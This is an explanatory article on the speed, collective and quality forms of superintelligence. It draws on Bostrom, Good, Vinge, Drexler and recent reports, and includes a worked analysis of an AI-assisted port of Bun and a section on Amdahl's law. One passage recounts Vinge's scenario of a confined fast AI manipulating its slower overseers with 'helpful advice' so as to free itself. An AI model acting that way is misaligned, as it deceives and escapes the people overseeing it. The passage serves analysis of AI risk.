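# Speed, Collective and Quality Superintelligence

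## The three forms and where the distinction came from

Superintelligence is hypothetical intelligence far above the human level in nearly everything people use their minds for. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because chess is only one domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the word into wide use with his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). In its third chapter, he distinguishes three ways a machine could exceed people. It could think as people do but much faster (speed), consist of very many minds working together (collective), or have better thoughts (quality). Forecasts depend on which of these the forecaster has in mind. If the work cannot be divided, a prediction that relies on a million copies of a human-level program fails, but one that relies on a single very fast program does not.

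### Bostrom's definitions

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on holding machines down to human ability, quote Bostrom's wording:

- *Speed superintelligence* is a system that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster".
- *Collective superintelligence* is a system of "a large number of smaller intellects" whose joint performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".
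- *Quality superintelligence* is a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

Bostrom illustrates speed superintelligence with a whole brain emulation, a working simulation of a human brain, on hardware that runs it ten thousand times faster than the original. The emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, in a passage reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* by the blogger Milan (2024). These times are consistent with the speedup, since ten hours of reading would take 3.6 seconds and a five-hour afternoon would give the emulation nearly six years of sleepless work. To the emulation, the outside world would seem almost to stand still. Bostrom imagines a friend's dropped teacup sinking towards the carpet for several hours, though a one-metre fall would seem to last about an hour and a quarter at that speed.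 The emulation need not think any better than an ordinary person.

A company is the everyday example of the collective form. A firm can design every part of a smartphone, which no single employee could do, because the job breaks into human-sized pieces that many people can work on at once. *Are corporations superintelligent*, an introductory article from AISafety.info, gives this example but notes that no number of staff will ever write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at a second per move. A firm is therefore a collective intelligence but not a collective superintelligence. Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to outperform "current cognitive systems", and firms are among them.

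Quality superintelligence is harder to illustrate because, by assumption, people do not have it. AISafety.info gives the example that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, while Einstein succeeded. Nobody can test this, and Einstein was human, so the example shows the direction of the difference but not its size. Bostrom's own comparisons use the larger gap between people and other animals. A quality superintelligence must also think at least as fast as a human, which excludes a mind that has superb thoughts but needs a century for each.

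Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a guide written for an online reading group on the book, illustrates the three forms with baking. One can be a better baker by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. Grace adds that working as a collective seems to be a means of getting things done faster or better, and perhaps not a separate way of being intelligent. This seems right, because "collective" describes how a system is built, while "speed" and "quality" describe how it performs. One machine can therefore fit two or all three of the definitions. A system can also have one form without another. Trazzi and Yampolskiy point out that an AI on restricted hardware might think no faster than a person and still be superintelligent in quality. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually produce the others, but that would not make them the same at the start.

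### From Good to Drexler

The idea is about fifty years older than the book. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

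Good's definition does not separate speed from quality, but the engineering discussion that follows it comes close. Good expected computers to pulse about a million times faster than the brain, and still doubted that this would be enough. By the paper's figures, the human cortex has about five billion neurons working at the same time, so an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" as well as fast. Good allowed that a machine with reliable parts might need fewer operations, since neurons are unreliable and the brain must use much of its capacity for redundancy. The discussion concerns parallelism among the components of a single mind, not a society of minds.

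Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, drew the distinction between a fast mind and a better one in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), while discussing whether an AI could be kept confined. Suppose you were confined to your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you. Over some years of your own time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Vinge called this fast thinking "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a sped-up human-equivalent mind, though he admitted that it is hard to be precise about what it would be like. To argue that the difference matters, he asked whether a dog's mind, sped up until it had lived through a thousand years, would have reached even one idea of the kind that people have.

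A thousand years of thought would presumably not give a dog human insight. This is weaker evidence about people, who could use the time to take notes, learn new methods and build instruments, as a dog could not. Vinge's example shows that speed does not help below some threshold of ability, but it does not show whether people fall below such a threshold for problems that matter. Vinge nonetheless thought that most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak kind, and that the strong kind was the better guide to the future. Vinge also included the collective form among the possible routes to superhuman intelligence, suggesting that large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users.

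Bostrom's earlier writing contains the ideas behind the three forms but not the classification. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) measured superintelligence against the best human brains. Bostrom's short essay answering the 2009 Edge question listed speed, "qualitative" advantages and ease of copying as separate strengths that machines would have. The 2014 book turned this list into three kinds of system.

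Most of these writers pictured a mind, or something much like one. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected to this picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which described advanced AI as a body of services, such as translation, design, planning and testing other systems. The whole is general because one of its services is developing new ones, so if it lacks an ability, it can produce a component that has it. A part of such a body could be superintelligent without resembling a person. For example, a translation system might have a deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology but use it only to translate texts.

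Drexler's model is closest to Bostrom's collective form, but its components need not be "intellects". Many of them could be narrow tools, and the superhuman ability would belong to the organization. The report had envisioned specialized systems for specialized services. Four years later, in *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler conceded that language models had since shown that one general system can translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler also allowed that general agents might be more directly within reach than the report had supposed. This matters for the collective form because breadth no longer requires a large assembly of different parts. The concession leaves intact Drexler's claim that superhuman competence, in human affairs and in AI alike, comes from structured organizations whose parts have different knowledge and skills.

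### Models, agents and copies

Applying these definitions to present AI requires a few technical terms. A *model* is a trained neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It normally writes them one at a time, with each token depending on those before it, so tokens per second is a rough measure of how fast the model thinks. An *agent* is a model set up to take a series of actions towards a goal, often with tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

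A *copy* is one running instance of a model. Many copies can run at once, all with the same weights and therefore the same skills. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that a machine's memory can be duplicated along with its program. Unlike a new human employee, a copy can therefore start work with everything the original had learned on the job.

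*Serial* work consists of steps that must wait for earlier steps. *Parallel* work consists of parts that different workers can do at the same time. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens per second and has to write a book of ten chapters, each 10,000 tokens long. One copy needs 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If the chapters are independent, ten copies can write one each and finish in 100 seconds. The total work is unchanged, but the *wall-clock time*, the time an outside observer has to wait, has fallen by a factor of ten. If every chapter has to build on the one before, nine of the ten copies are always idle and the book still takes 17 minutes. A single copy running ten times as fast would finish in 100 seconds in either case.

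Grace makes the same point with people. Someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Collectives also have to spend effort on communication. Grace concludes that a speed intelligence can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well, but raises the possible exception that groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches. The reply is that one fast mind could try different approaches in turn. This works if the mind is capable of them, but is less convincing where the group's members know things the fast mind has never learned. The conclusion is also limited to comparable collectives, and in practice whoever owns more computers can run more copies but cannot necessarily make any one copy run faster.

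### Better than whom?

Writers differ over what a machine must surpass to count as superintelligent. Good compared the machine with any one man, however clever. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) requires cognitive abilities that surpass "human beings in virtually all domains", but does not specify whether those human beings are working alone or together. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), also by Yampolskiy, considers an AI that combined the separate abilities of all individual people. It would on average outperform any person, but perhaps not humanity as a whole. Such an AI would be superintelligent by Good's standard, but might not be if the standard were humanity as a whole.

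The DeepMind report uses a much stricter definition. It first defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Genewein and colleagues ask the reader to imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, and perhaps ten or more times faster.

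The standard includes a date because people become more capable with better tools. In the extreme case, a group could match any ASI by first building an ASI and then giving it the problem. Ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to do that. The authors considered another standard, under which a system is an ASI if a large group of people can add nothing to its performance. They rejected it, partly because it might be much harder to meet. They also accept that a system at expert level in every field, but above it in none, would arguably be a kind of superintelligence, somewhere between their definitions of AGI and ASI.

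The definition uses a group as its bar for a practical reason. A single ASI may consist of millions of instances acting in parallel, and it is awkward to decide whether that is one mind or many. Comparing it with a large human collective avoids the question. But this choice builds the collective form into the definition. For example, 20,000 experts, at the low end of "tens of thousands", put in 200,000 person-years over ten years. To do the same work in one year, a machine that thinks no better and no faster than an expert needs 200,000 copies, assuming that they lose nothing in coordination. If each copy runs ten times as fast, it needs 20,000.

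A single mind is in a much worse position. Bostrom's emulation, at ten thousand times human speed, is a speed superintelligence by any reading of the 2014 definition, and it does ten thousand years of thinking in one year. Even if it never rests while the experts keep office hours, it falls short of their total by a factor of four or five. Hours don't measure results, however. A lone mind spends no time coordinating with others, and one of sufficiently high quality might not need as many hours. Still, a system can pass this test only by being a very large group or by matching the work of one, and the best estimate of when that will happen depends heavily on how well the work of many copies adds up. The tenfold requirement also tests speed, especially on problems with long chains of serial steps, where extra copies are of little use. Quality matters too, because Genewein and colleagues define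 the human collective's performance in a footnote as the best it could achieve, "whether that is via the best individual or an optimally-sized group", so the ASI has to outperform the best individual as well as the group.

Other authors have also moved from the person to the group. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building such systems, describes superintelligent machines that run hundreds of times faster than people, hold far more in mind and form larger and more effective aggregates. What they could supplant, on this account, is companies and nations. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) reserves its top level for agents that surpass "expert ensembles" in every family of tasks tested, and that also meet conditions on self-improvement and coordination. It gives a formula for the margin of victory in each family:

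*m* = (*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>H</sub>) / (*s* / √*n*)

Here *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>H</sub> are the average scores of the agent and the experts, *s* is the standard deviation of the difference in their scores across tasks, and *n* is the number of tasks. The agent passes if *m* is at least some threshold, for instance 2. This tests whether the lead is real, but even a small lead can pass if there are enough tasks. With 400 tasks, √*n* is 20, so an average lead of one tenth of a standard deviation gives *m* = 2. Bostrom's "vastly outstrips" means a much larger lead than that, although both definitions use a group as the benchmark.

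*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines definitions of AGI that require a machine to match or exceed people on "any" or "most" cognitive tasks. It finds that these definitions do not specify which tasks count, how to combine the scores, or what result would count as success, so anyone who claims that a machine meets one has to supply all three. "Virtually all domains" leaves the same things unspecified, whether the machine is compared with one person or twenty thousand.

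## How to tell which form a case shows

News of an AI achievement usually gives the result, the time it took and perhaps the number of agents. This is not enough to tell whether speed, the number of agents or better thinking produced the result. One way to find out is to imagine replacing one part of the case while keeping everything else the same, and ask whether the result would still happen.

### Three substitution questions

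1. Could ordinary experts get the same result if they had much more time?
2. Could one copy get it if it had the whole group's working hours?
3. Does the result disappear when weaker members replace the original ones?

If ordinary experts could do the same work given much more time, the machine needed no thoughts that people could not have had, and its advantage lay in speed, numbers or both. If a good team could work for decades and still fail, quality is the likely explanation. The extra time needs a limit, because people can in principle carry out any computation by hand, so with unlimited time they would always succeed. A working lifetime seems a sensible limit. The experts must also be restricted to today's tools, just as the experts in the DeepMind definition have only the technology of 2010.

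Both answers can mislead. A proof that took great insight often looks easy afterwards, so people who know the solution tend to say yes too readily. A no may reflect a lack of information rather than insight. A model that has read the records of ten million patients might find a pattern that no doctor could find in a lifetime of practice, but doctors with the same records and enough time might find it too.

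The one-copy question applies only to groups. If the answer is yes, the group's size only made the work finish sooner, and a single copy running fast enough could replace it. If the answer is no, the group may have supplied something its members lacked individually, such as a wider range of knowledge or an independent check on mistakes. With AI, the answer may also be no because a language model can attend to only so much text at once. One copy may lose track of a job that fifty copies can manage because each holds a fiftieth of it. A fair test therefore lets the single copy keep notes and start afresh from them. Even when the answer is yes, one copy might need only a small part of the group's total hours if the group's members kept repeating one another's work.

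In the weaker-members question, the members become less able while their number and organization stay the same. If the result survives, numbers and organization explain it. If it disappears, the members' ability was necessary, but it need not have been superhuman. A construction firm could not build bridges if ten-year-olds replaced its engineers, yet the engineers are not superintelligent. For the case to be evidence of quality superintelligence, the answer to the time question must also be no. It helps to weaken the members gradually. If the results get steadily worse, a larger number of weaker members might make up the loss, whereas a sudden collapse suggests a level of ability below which extra members are of little use.

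### What each form would look like

The first of three hypothetical systems is a mind of ordinary expert ability that runs at 1,000 times human speed. The second is a group of 1,000 ordinary experts. Both do a thousand years of thinking in a year. The third is a single mind that has far better thoughts but runs only at human speed, the slowest that Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence allows.

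| Task | One mind at 1,000 times human speed | 1,000 ordinary minds | One far better mind at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An emergency with ten minutes to decide | A week of thought, but ten minutes of information | Ten minutes each, with little time to compare notes | Ten minutes, which may be enough to see the answer |
| A proof of 300 steps, each a month's work that builds on the last | About 9 days | 25 years, unless the steps can be divided | 25 years, or far less if it finds a shorter proof |
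| A literature search through 10,000 papers, at an hour each | 10 hours | 10 hours, plus the time to merge the findings | 10,000 hours, minus whatever it knows it can skip |
| Running a company | Deals with every matter in turn, and waits for people to reply | Deals with 1,000 matters at once, but agrees on plans slowly | Makes excellent plans, but holds one conversation at a time |
| Five rounds of experiments that take a year each | 5 years, with 5,000 years to think | 5 years, or less if the rounds can run side by side | Fewer rounds, if it chooses better experiments |

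The group is slow in the emergency for a reason that *Superintelligence 5* illustrates with the theft of chewing gum from Target, an American chain of shops. An employee can try to stop the thief as quickly as someone guarding their own gum could. But the organization as a whole adds only the thinking its managers did beforehand, perhaps over months or years, when they set up the procedures and incentives. A group that has prepared for an emergency may therefore respond very well, and an observer could easily mistake its preparation for quick thinking.

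Running the company is harder to classify than it looks. A conversation at human speed would leave the fast mind idle for all but a thousandth of the time, so it could hold a thousand conversations by switching among them, if it could remember them all. Faster thinking would do little to shorten the experiments. One commenter on Grace's guide points out that even a superintelligent drug developer would have to wait years to see what happened to the patients. A thousand minds with a thousand laboratories might avoid some of the waiting, but much of that gain would come from the laboratories.

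The last column has the most conditions because "far better" does not specify better at what. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay from 2018, objects that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses: the whole range of human mental abilities, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. A mind that is far better at proofs would have to be far better at running companies too only if intelligence is a single measurable quantity. Superhuman performance on one of the five tasks is therefore weak evidence of superhuman performance on the others, whereas a mind known to be fast should be fast at every one that is limited by thinking time.

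### A fast mind or a group?

The group does not clearly beat the fast mind at any of the five tasks unless the group also has more laboratories. This fits Grace's argument that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can. She considered that a group with varied knowledge and approaches might be a counterexample, but replied that one fast mind could vary its approach over time.

That reply is weakest where the group's members know different things. The fast mind could get through a four-year degree in a day and a half if all the material were in writing. But if each of the thousand experts has ten years of experience, the group has 10,000 years in all. The fast mind would need ten years to match that, and longer if the experience came from patients or customers who live at the ordinary pace. The counterexample is therefore strong for a group of people, at least at the start, but much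 weaker for copies of one model, because they begin with the same knowledge.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, questions whether adding members keeps making a group more intelligent. He imagines a virtual society that uses extra computing power only to add members. The society might produce more inventions per year, but each member would be as limited as before. Hutter accepts that an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but says it is not obvious that the colony's intelligence keeps increasing as it grows without limit. He also sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more people take part.

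### Speed or better thinking?

Speed and quality are harder to tell apart. Hutter considers an agent that interacts with its environment. If both speed up equally, their interaction stays the same, and only someone with an outside clock could tell the difference. If only the agent speeds up, it gets less information for each hour of its own thinking, but it can think longer about each thing it observes, which should lead to better decisions. Anyone who judges the agent by what it decides in a given hour will find that it has become more intelligent, although only its speed has changed.

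In chess, for example, a perfect player would follow every line of play to the end of the game, which no computer can do in practice. A faster computer searches further and so finds better moves. Hutter concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is not easy to draw, but he notes that people are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster.

Hutter also observes that many algorithms improve with more computing power, but that on complex problems, usually those that involve learning, they level off short of the best solution. This suggests testing whether two systems differ in speed or quality by giving the slower system more time. The difference was speed if its answers improve until they match those of the faster one, and quality if they level off at a lower standard.

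A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* proposes looking at how the time needed changes across many tasks. If a system gets steadily faster, the time for every fixed task falls steadily, whereas if it gets steadily better, the time for some tasks drops suddenly because it can now do something it couldn't do before. The commenter's example is an algorithm that finds approximate solutions. Once it can guarantee an answer within 15% of the best, every problem that requires such an answer suddenly becomes solvable.

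This is useful but not decisive, since better ideas can also look like speed. As another commenter notes, a search method may improve from about *n*² steps to about *n* log *n*. For a million items, that cuts a trillion steps to about 20 million, a factor of 50,000. Someone timing the machine would see it finish faster, although the cause was a better idea. It therefore helps to ask how the gain came about. Running the same program on faster chips is a clear case of speed, while using a new method that a person could also have used by hand is not.

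### One mind or many?

The one-copy question depends on a clear idea of what one mind is. Recent work on reasoning models, language models trained to write out a long "chain of thought" before they answer, makes this less clear. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models built from the same bases on 8,262 problems. The reasoning models were much more likely to pose questions and then answer them, to change perspective and to reconcile conflicting views, even after allowing for their longer reasoning. On one chemistry problem, another language model, used as a judge, identified five voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, including a sceptic who kept rechecking assumptions, but only one in the ordinary model's. Kim and colleagues call reasoning with several voices a "society of thought".

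The voices might have been only a style of writing, so the researchers tested whether changing the model's internal activity would change its accuracy. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they found a pattern of activity that goes with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They amplified it while the model worked on 1,024 puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and when they pushed the pattern the other way, it fell to 23.8%. In a separate experiment, they trained a small model with rewards for correct answers and formatting but none for conversation, and it still began to question and contradict itself. They also trained two versions of the same model, one on dialogues and the other on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps of further training, the dialogue version solved about 38% of the puzzles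 and the monologue version 28%.

These results are fairly good evidence that the conversational habit helps, but weaker evidence that anything like a group is present. Amplifying surprise also made the model check its answers more often, which may explain part of the gain. Another model judged how many voices there were. When the researchers tested it on human debates with the speakers' names removed, it assigned words to the right person 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. But a chain of thought, unlike a debate, has no known number of speakers. The training experiments used small models and simple tasks. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the reasoning is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind simulating such a discussion.

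Either way, the work supports Grace's reply about diversity, since one system evidently can approach a problem in different ways in turn. This support does not extend to differences in knowledge, because all the voices use the same weights.

Two members of the same team, writing with the philosopher Benjamin Bratton, go further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026). They argue that intelligence has always been social, and that even "human scale" is unclear as a measure because human intelligence is already collective. An agent can now split into copies, give them subtasks and recombine the results. Each copy could do the same, so the number of minds would change from one minute to the next. From this they infer that the next leap in intelligence will come from societies of people and agents, and that the idea of a single enormous mind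 is almost certainly wrong. The team's experiments do not support so strong a claim, because they show only that a conversational way of reasoning helps one model. They do not show that many agents will outdo a single better one.

Counting the minds that can work at the same time is a rough rule, but it is enough for forecasting. The voices in a chain of thought take turns because the model writes one token after another, so adding a voice makes the reasoning longer, whereas an added copy of the model can work alongside the others. By this rule, a society of thought counts as one mind, and an agent that splits into ten copies counts as ten until they recombine.

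### A worked case: the port of Bun

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it with an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he is not neutral, but his account is detailed and includes the mistakes.

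Sumner first spent three hours in discussion with Claude, which produced a written guide to translating Zig into Rust, and then ran a trial on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning. Early on, the copies disrupted one another's work with commands that affected shared files, until Sumner had them forbidden. When the translation was complete, none of the code ran. At the start of one later stage, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the 64 copies divided among themselves. They then worked through the failures in Bun's existing tests until every test passed.

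The port works, though it was not flawless. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who leads the Zig project, doubts that the tests are enough to verify a million lines that no person has reviewed, since they had failed to catch many bugs in the old version. His doubt is reasonable, as Sumner lists 19 faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. But Sumner also says that he read much of the code himself and that the new version fixes 128 bugs found in the old one. The developer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his own installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and concluded that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices.

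Ordinary experts could almost certainly have done the port with more time. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Nobody tested this, but the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of five. The port is therefore not evidence of quality superintelligence. Speed and numbers did make it worthwhile, since Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on it because they would have had to stop improving Bun in the meantime.

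*Could one copy have done it with the group's hours?* It probably could have, if it started afresh for each review and so judged the code without seeing the reasoning behind it. The stages had to run in order, but the work within each was easy to divide. If the 64 copies had worked around the clock for 11 days, they would have put in about 17,000 hours, which would take one copy almost two years. They were certainly idle for part of that time. The copies wrote 690 million tokens, and at an assumed 100 tokens per second, the writing alone would take one copy about 1,900 hours, or 80 days.

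The same figures help separate the effect of speed from the effect of the number of copies. Three engineers work about 6,000 hours in a year. Depending on which total is more accurate, an hour of one copy's work was worth between 20 minutes and three hours of an engineer's time, so individual copies were not dramatically faster than people at this job. Most of the gain came from running 64 copies day and night.

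*Would weaker members have failed?* Sumner did not repeat the port with an older model, so the best evidence comes from a similar project. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The finished compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system. Carlini reports that earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and that Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler could pass large sets of tests. This suggests that the port also depended on members above some level of ability, and that 64 copies of a much weaker model would have produced a lot of code that did not work.

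The question also applies to the one human member. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely names two conditions, apart from money, for repeating the rewrite: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, and extremely thorough tests. Bun had both before the copies started. The port is therefore a case of collective intelligence, with capable members working at roughly human speed. It falls well short of collective superintelligence, which would have to outperform existing groups by a wide margin across many general domains, including domains where nobody has written tests in advance.

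## How much a speed advantage is worth

The copies of Claude that ported Bun worked at roughly the pace of human engineers, although their chips run at billions of cycles a second and a brain cell can fire only a few hundred times a second. Most of the hardware's speed advantage evidently does not translate into faster work.

### From neurons and chips to thoughts

Bostrom begins his case for fast machine minds by comparing the components of brains and computers. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary microprocessor in 2014 ran at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, but processors can communicate at the speed of light, which is 2.5 million times faster. Faster signals also allow a larger mind. Bostrom calculates that if a signal must be able to reach any other part of the system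 and return within a hundredth of a second, a biological brain can occupy no more than about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic one could be as big as a dwarf planet.

Neither ratio measures how much faster a machine would think. A clock cycle is a far smaller step than a neuron's pulse, because a neuron combines signals from thousands of others, and tens of billions of neurons do this at the same time. The brain therefore needs few steps in sequence, and Bostrom notes that anything it does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred of them. A language model performs an enormous amount of arithmetic for each token. Today's leading models typically produce 60 tokens per second. In the time one token takes, a processor running at two billion cycles per second goes through 33 million cycles, and a neuron could fire about three times.

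Much of the delay comes from fetching the model's weights from memory, which the hardware has to do for every token. If a model uses 100 billion weights of one byte each, and the memory delivers eight trillion bytes a second, the model can write at most 80 tokens per second, however fast the processor does arithmetic. Spreading the weights over many chips shortens the fetch, but the chips must then exchange results for every token. Providers keep prices down by serving many customers with each fetch, so a customer who wants more speed generally has to share the hardware with fewer others.

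Models read much faster than they write because the whole text is available from the start and they can process its tokens in parallel. Genewein and colleagues note that current models can read several books in seconds.

### How fast current models write

Artificial Analysis independently measured Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, at 55 to 69 tokens per second, depending on the setting, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54. Fable 5.2 writes up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, its predecessor, according to Business Today.

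Some models run much faster for customers who pay more. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times its standard speed. GPT-6 Astra followed in September at up to 300 tokens per second, according to IT之家's *最高每秒 300 个词元* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's developer conference.

An English token is about three quarters of a word on average, which allows a rough comparison with people:

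| | Words per minute | Compared with speech |
|---|---|---|
| An adult typing | 40 | 0.3 times |
| An adult speaking | 150 | 1 |
| An adult reading silently | 240 | 1.6 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 at 62 tokens per second | 2,800 | 19 times |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast at 300 | 13,500 | 90 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast at 750 | 34,000 | 225 times |

The last column exaggerates the difference in speed of thought, because much human thinking never becomes words, while a reasoning model does a large part of its thinking by writing. The difference was smaller in the Bun port, where an hour of one copy's time was worth at most about three hours of an engineer's. The time a machine takes to finish a task, compared with the time a person takes, is therefore a better measure of how fast it thinks than the number of words each produces.

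Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a standard price of $40 per million output tokens and a price of $80 for a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI's *Fast mode* also lists up to 2.5 times the standard speed, and the company's price list, *Flagship models*, shows that this doubles the price of GPT-6.2 Astra from $40 to $80. Ultrafast costs three times the standard rate for the same model until the end of February 2027 and six times after that.

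An agent writing a million tokens at 80 per second would take about three and a half hours. Fast mode would cut that to less than an hour and a half. Excluding the charge for input, the customer pays $40 to save two hours, which is cheap if an engineer is waiting for the result. The higher price buys serial speed, but if the job divides neatly, several ordinary copies could save the same two hours at no extra charge, because each token would still cost the standard price.

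### How the world looks to a fast mind

A mind running at *s* times human speed does *s* seconds' worth of human thinking every second. At 100 times human speed, an eight-hour night lasts 33 subjective days. At a million times, a one-second delay lasts about 11.6 subjective days, and the night lasts more than 900 years.

Distance matters more at such speeds. Bostrom points out that light is about a million times faster than a jet plane, so to a mind sped up a million times, a message to the other side of the world would seem to take about as long as the flight does for a passenger today. Light travels halfway round the globe in about 0.07 seconds, which such a mind would experience as about 19 hours. Very fast minds that wanted to talk at length would have a reason to move close together.

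In Hutter's account, people outside a society of such minds could record what the fast minds did and study it in slow motion, but they would fall further behind, and eventually their recording equipment would fail to keep up. The fast minds could still send them information slowly enough for them to absorb. A mild version of this problem already exists. At 240 words a minute, a person needs well over two hours to read what GPT-5.6 Sol can write in one minute.

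"Subjective time" here means the amount of thinking that fits into an interval. It does not imply that the machine finds waiting tedious. As Genewein and colleagues point out, a computer can be stopped for as long as its owner likes, so a program need not experience an overnight wait at all. A delay wastes the thinking that the machine could have done in the meantime, so little is lost if it has other work to do.

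### Amdahl's law

Even when a machine has other work, the project that is waiting gets no closer to completion. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described the limit that this puts on any partial speed-up. Let *f* be the share of the original time taken by the work that is sped up, and let *s* be its speed-up. Then

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

The denominator is the new duration divided by the old one. For example, if a researcher spends 90 days of a 100-day project thinking and 10 waiting, a mind 100 times faster would do the thinking in 0.9 days but still wait for 10. The project would take 10.9 days, making it about 9.2 times faster. Even an infinitely fast mind would need the 10 days of waiting, so the speed-up can never exceed 10. If thinking took half the original time, the limit would be 2, and if it took 99%, the limit would be 100.

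Past a certain point, reducing the waiting therefore saves more time than speeding up the mind. A mind only ten times faster than the researcher would finish the same project in 19 days. Making it another ten times faster would save 8.1 days, while cutting the wait from ten days to one would save nine.

Real projects have more than two parts, and each can have its own speed-up. Suppose that of the 100 days, 60 go on thinking, 30 on computer runs and 10 on waiting for colleagues to reply. The machine thinks 100 times faster and writes code that makes the runs three times faster, but the colleagues still take as long to reply. The project now takes 0.6 + 10 + 10 = 20.6 days, which is not quite five times faster. Thinking takes only 0.6 of those days, so further increases in mental speed could save no more than that.

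In research, the limit depends heavily on the kind of work:

- A biologist who spends three days planning and analysing an experiment in which cells must grow for two weeks can gain at most a factor of 1.2 from faster thought.
- An engineer who spends a week preparing a training run that takes three weeks can gain at most a factor of 1.33.
- A mathematician working alone with pen and paper has almost nothing to wait for, so the limit is very high.

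In its announcement of Ultrafast, OpenAI says that its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning, and that it expects the faster service to allow several rounds in a working day. That depends on how much of the time the model spends writing. Suppose a batch takes ten hours and the model spends nine of them writing. If the model writes 14 times as fast, the batch takes about an hour and forty minutes, and the team can run four in a working day. If the model spends only five hours writing and the experiments take the other five to run, the batch still takes nearly five and a half hours.

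Amdahl's law also affects a well-known argument that machine progress could accelerate without limit. Hutter traces the argument to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, and retells Eliezer Yudkowsky's version. It assumes that computing speed doubles every two years. Once computers do the research, each doubling takes two *subjective* years, and the researchers run twice as fast after each one. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to four years, at which point speed would become infinite.

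Hutter accepts that physics would probably prevent a literal infinity. The result also changes if manufacturing the new computers cannot be sped up. Suppose that manufacturing originally takes a tenth of each two-year cycle and never gets faster. The intervals between doublings become 2 years, 1.1 years, 0.65 years and so on, and never fall below 0.2 years. The first ten doublings, which make the machines about a thousand times faster, now take 5.6 years instead of 4. The next ten take two years instead of a day and a half. A small share of work that cannot be sped up makes little difference at first, but eventually determines how long each doubling takes.

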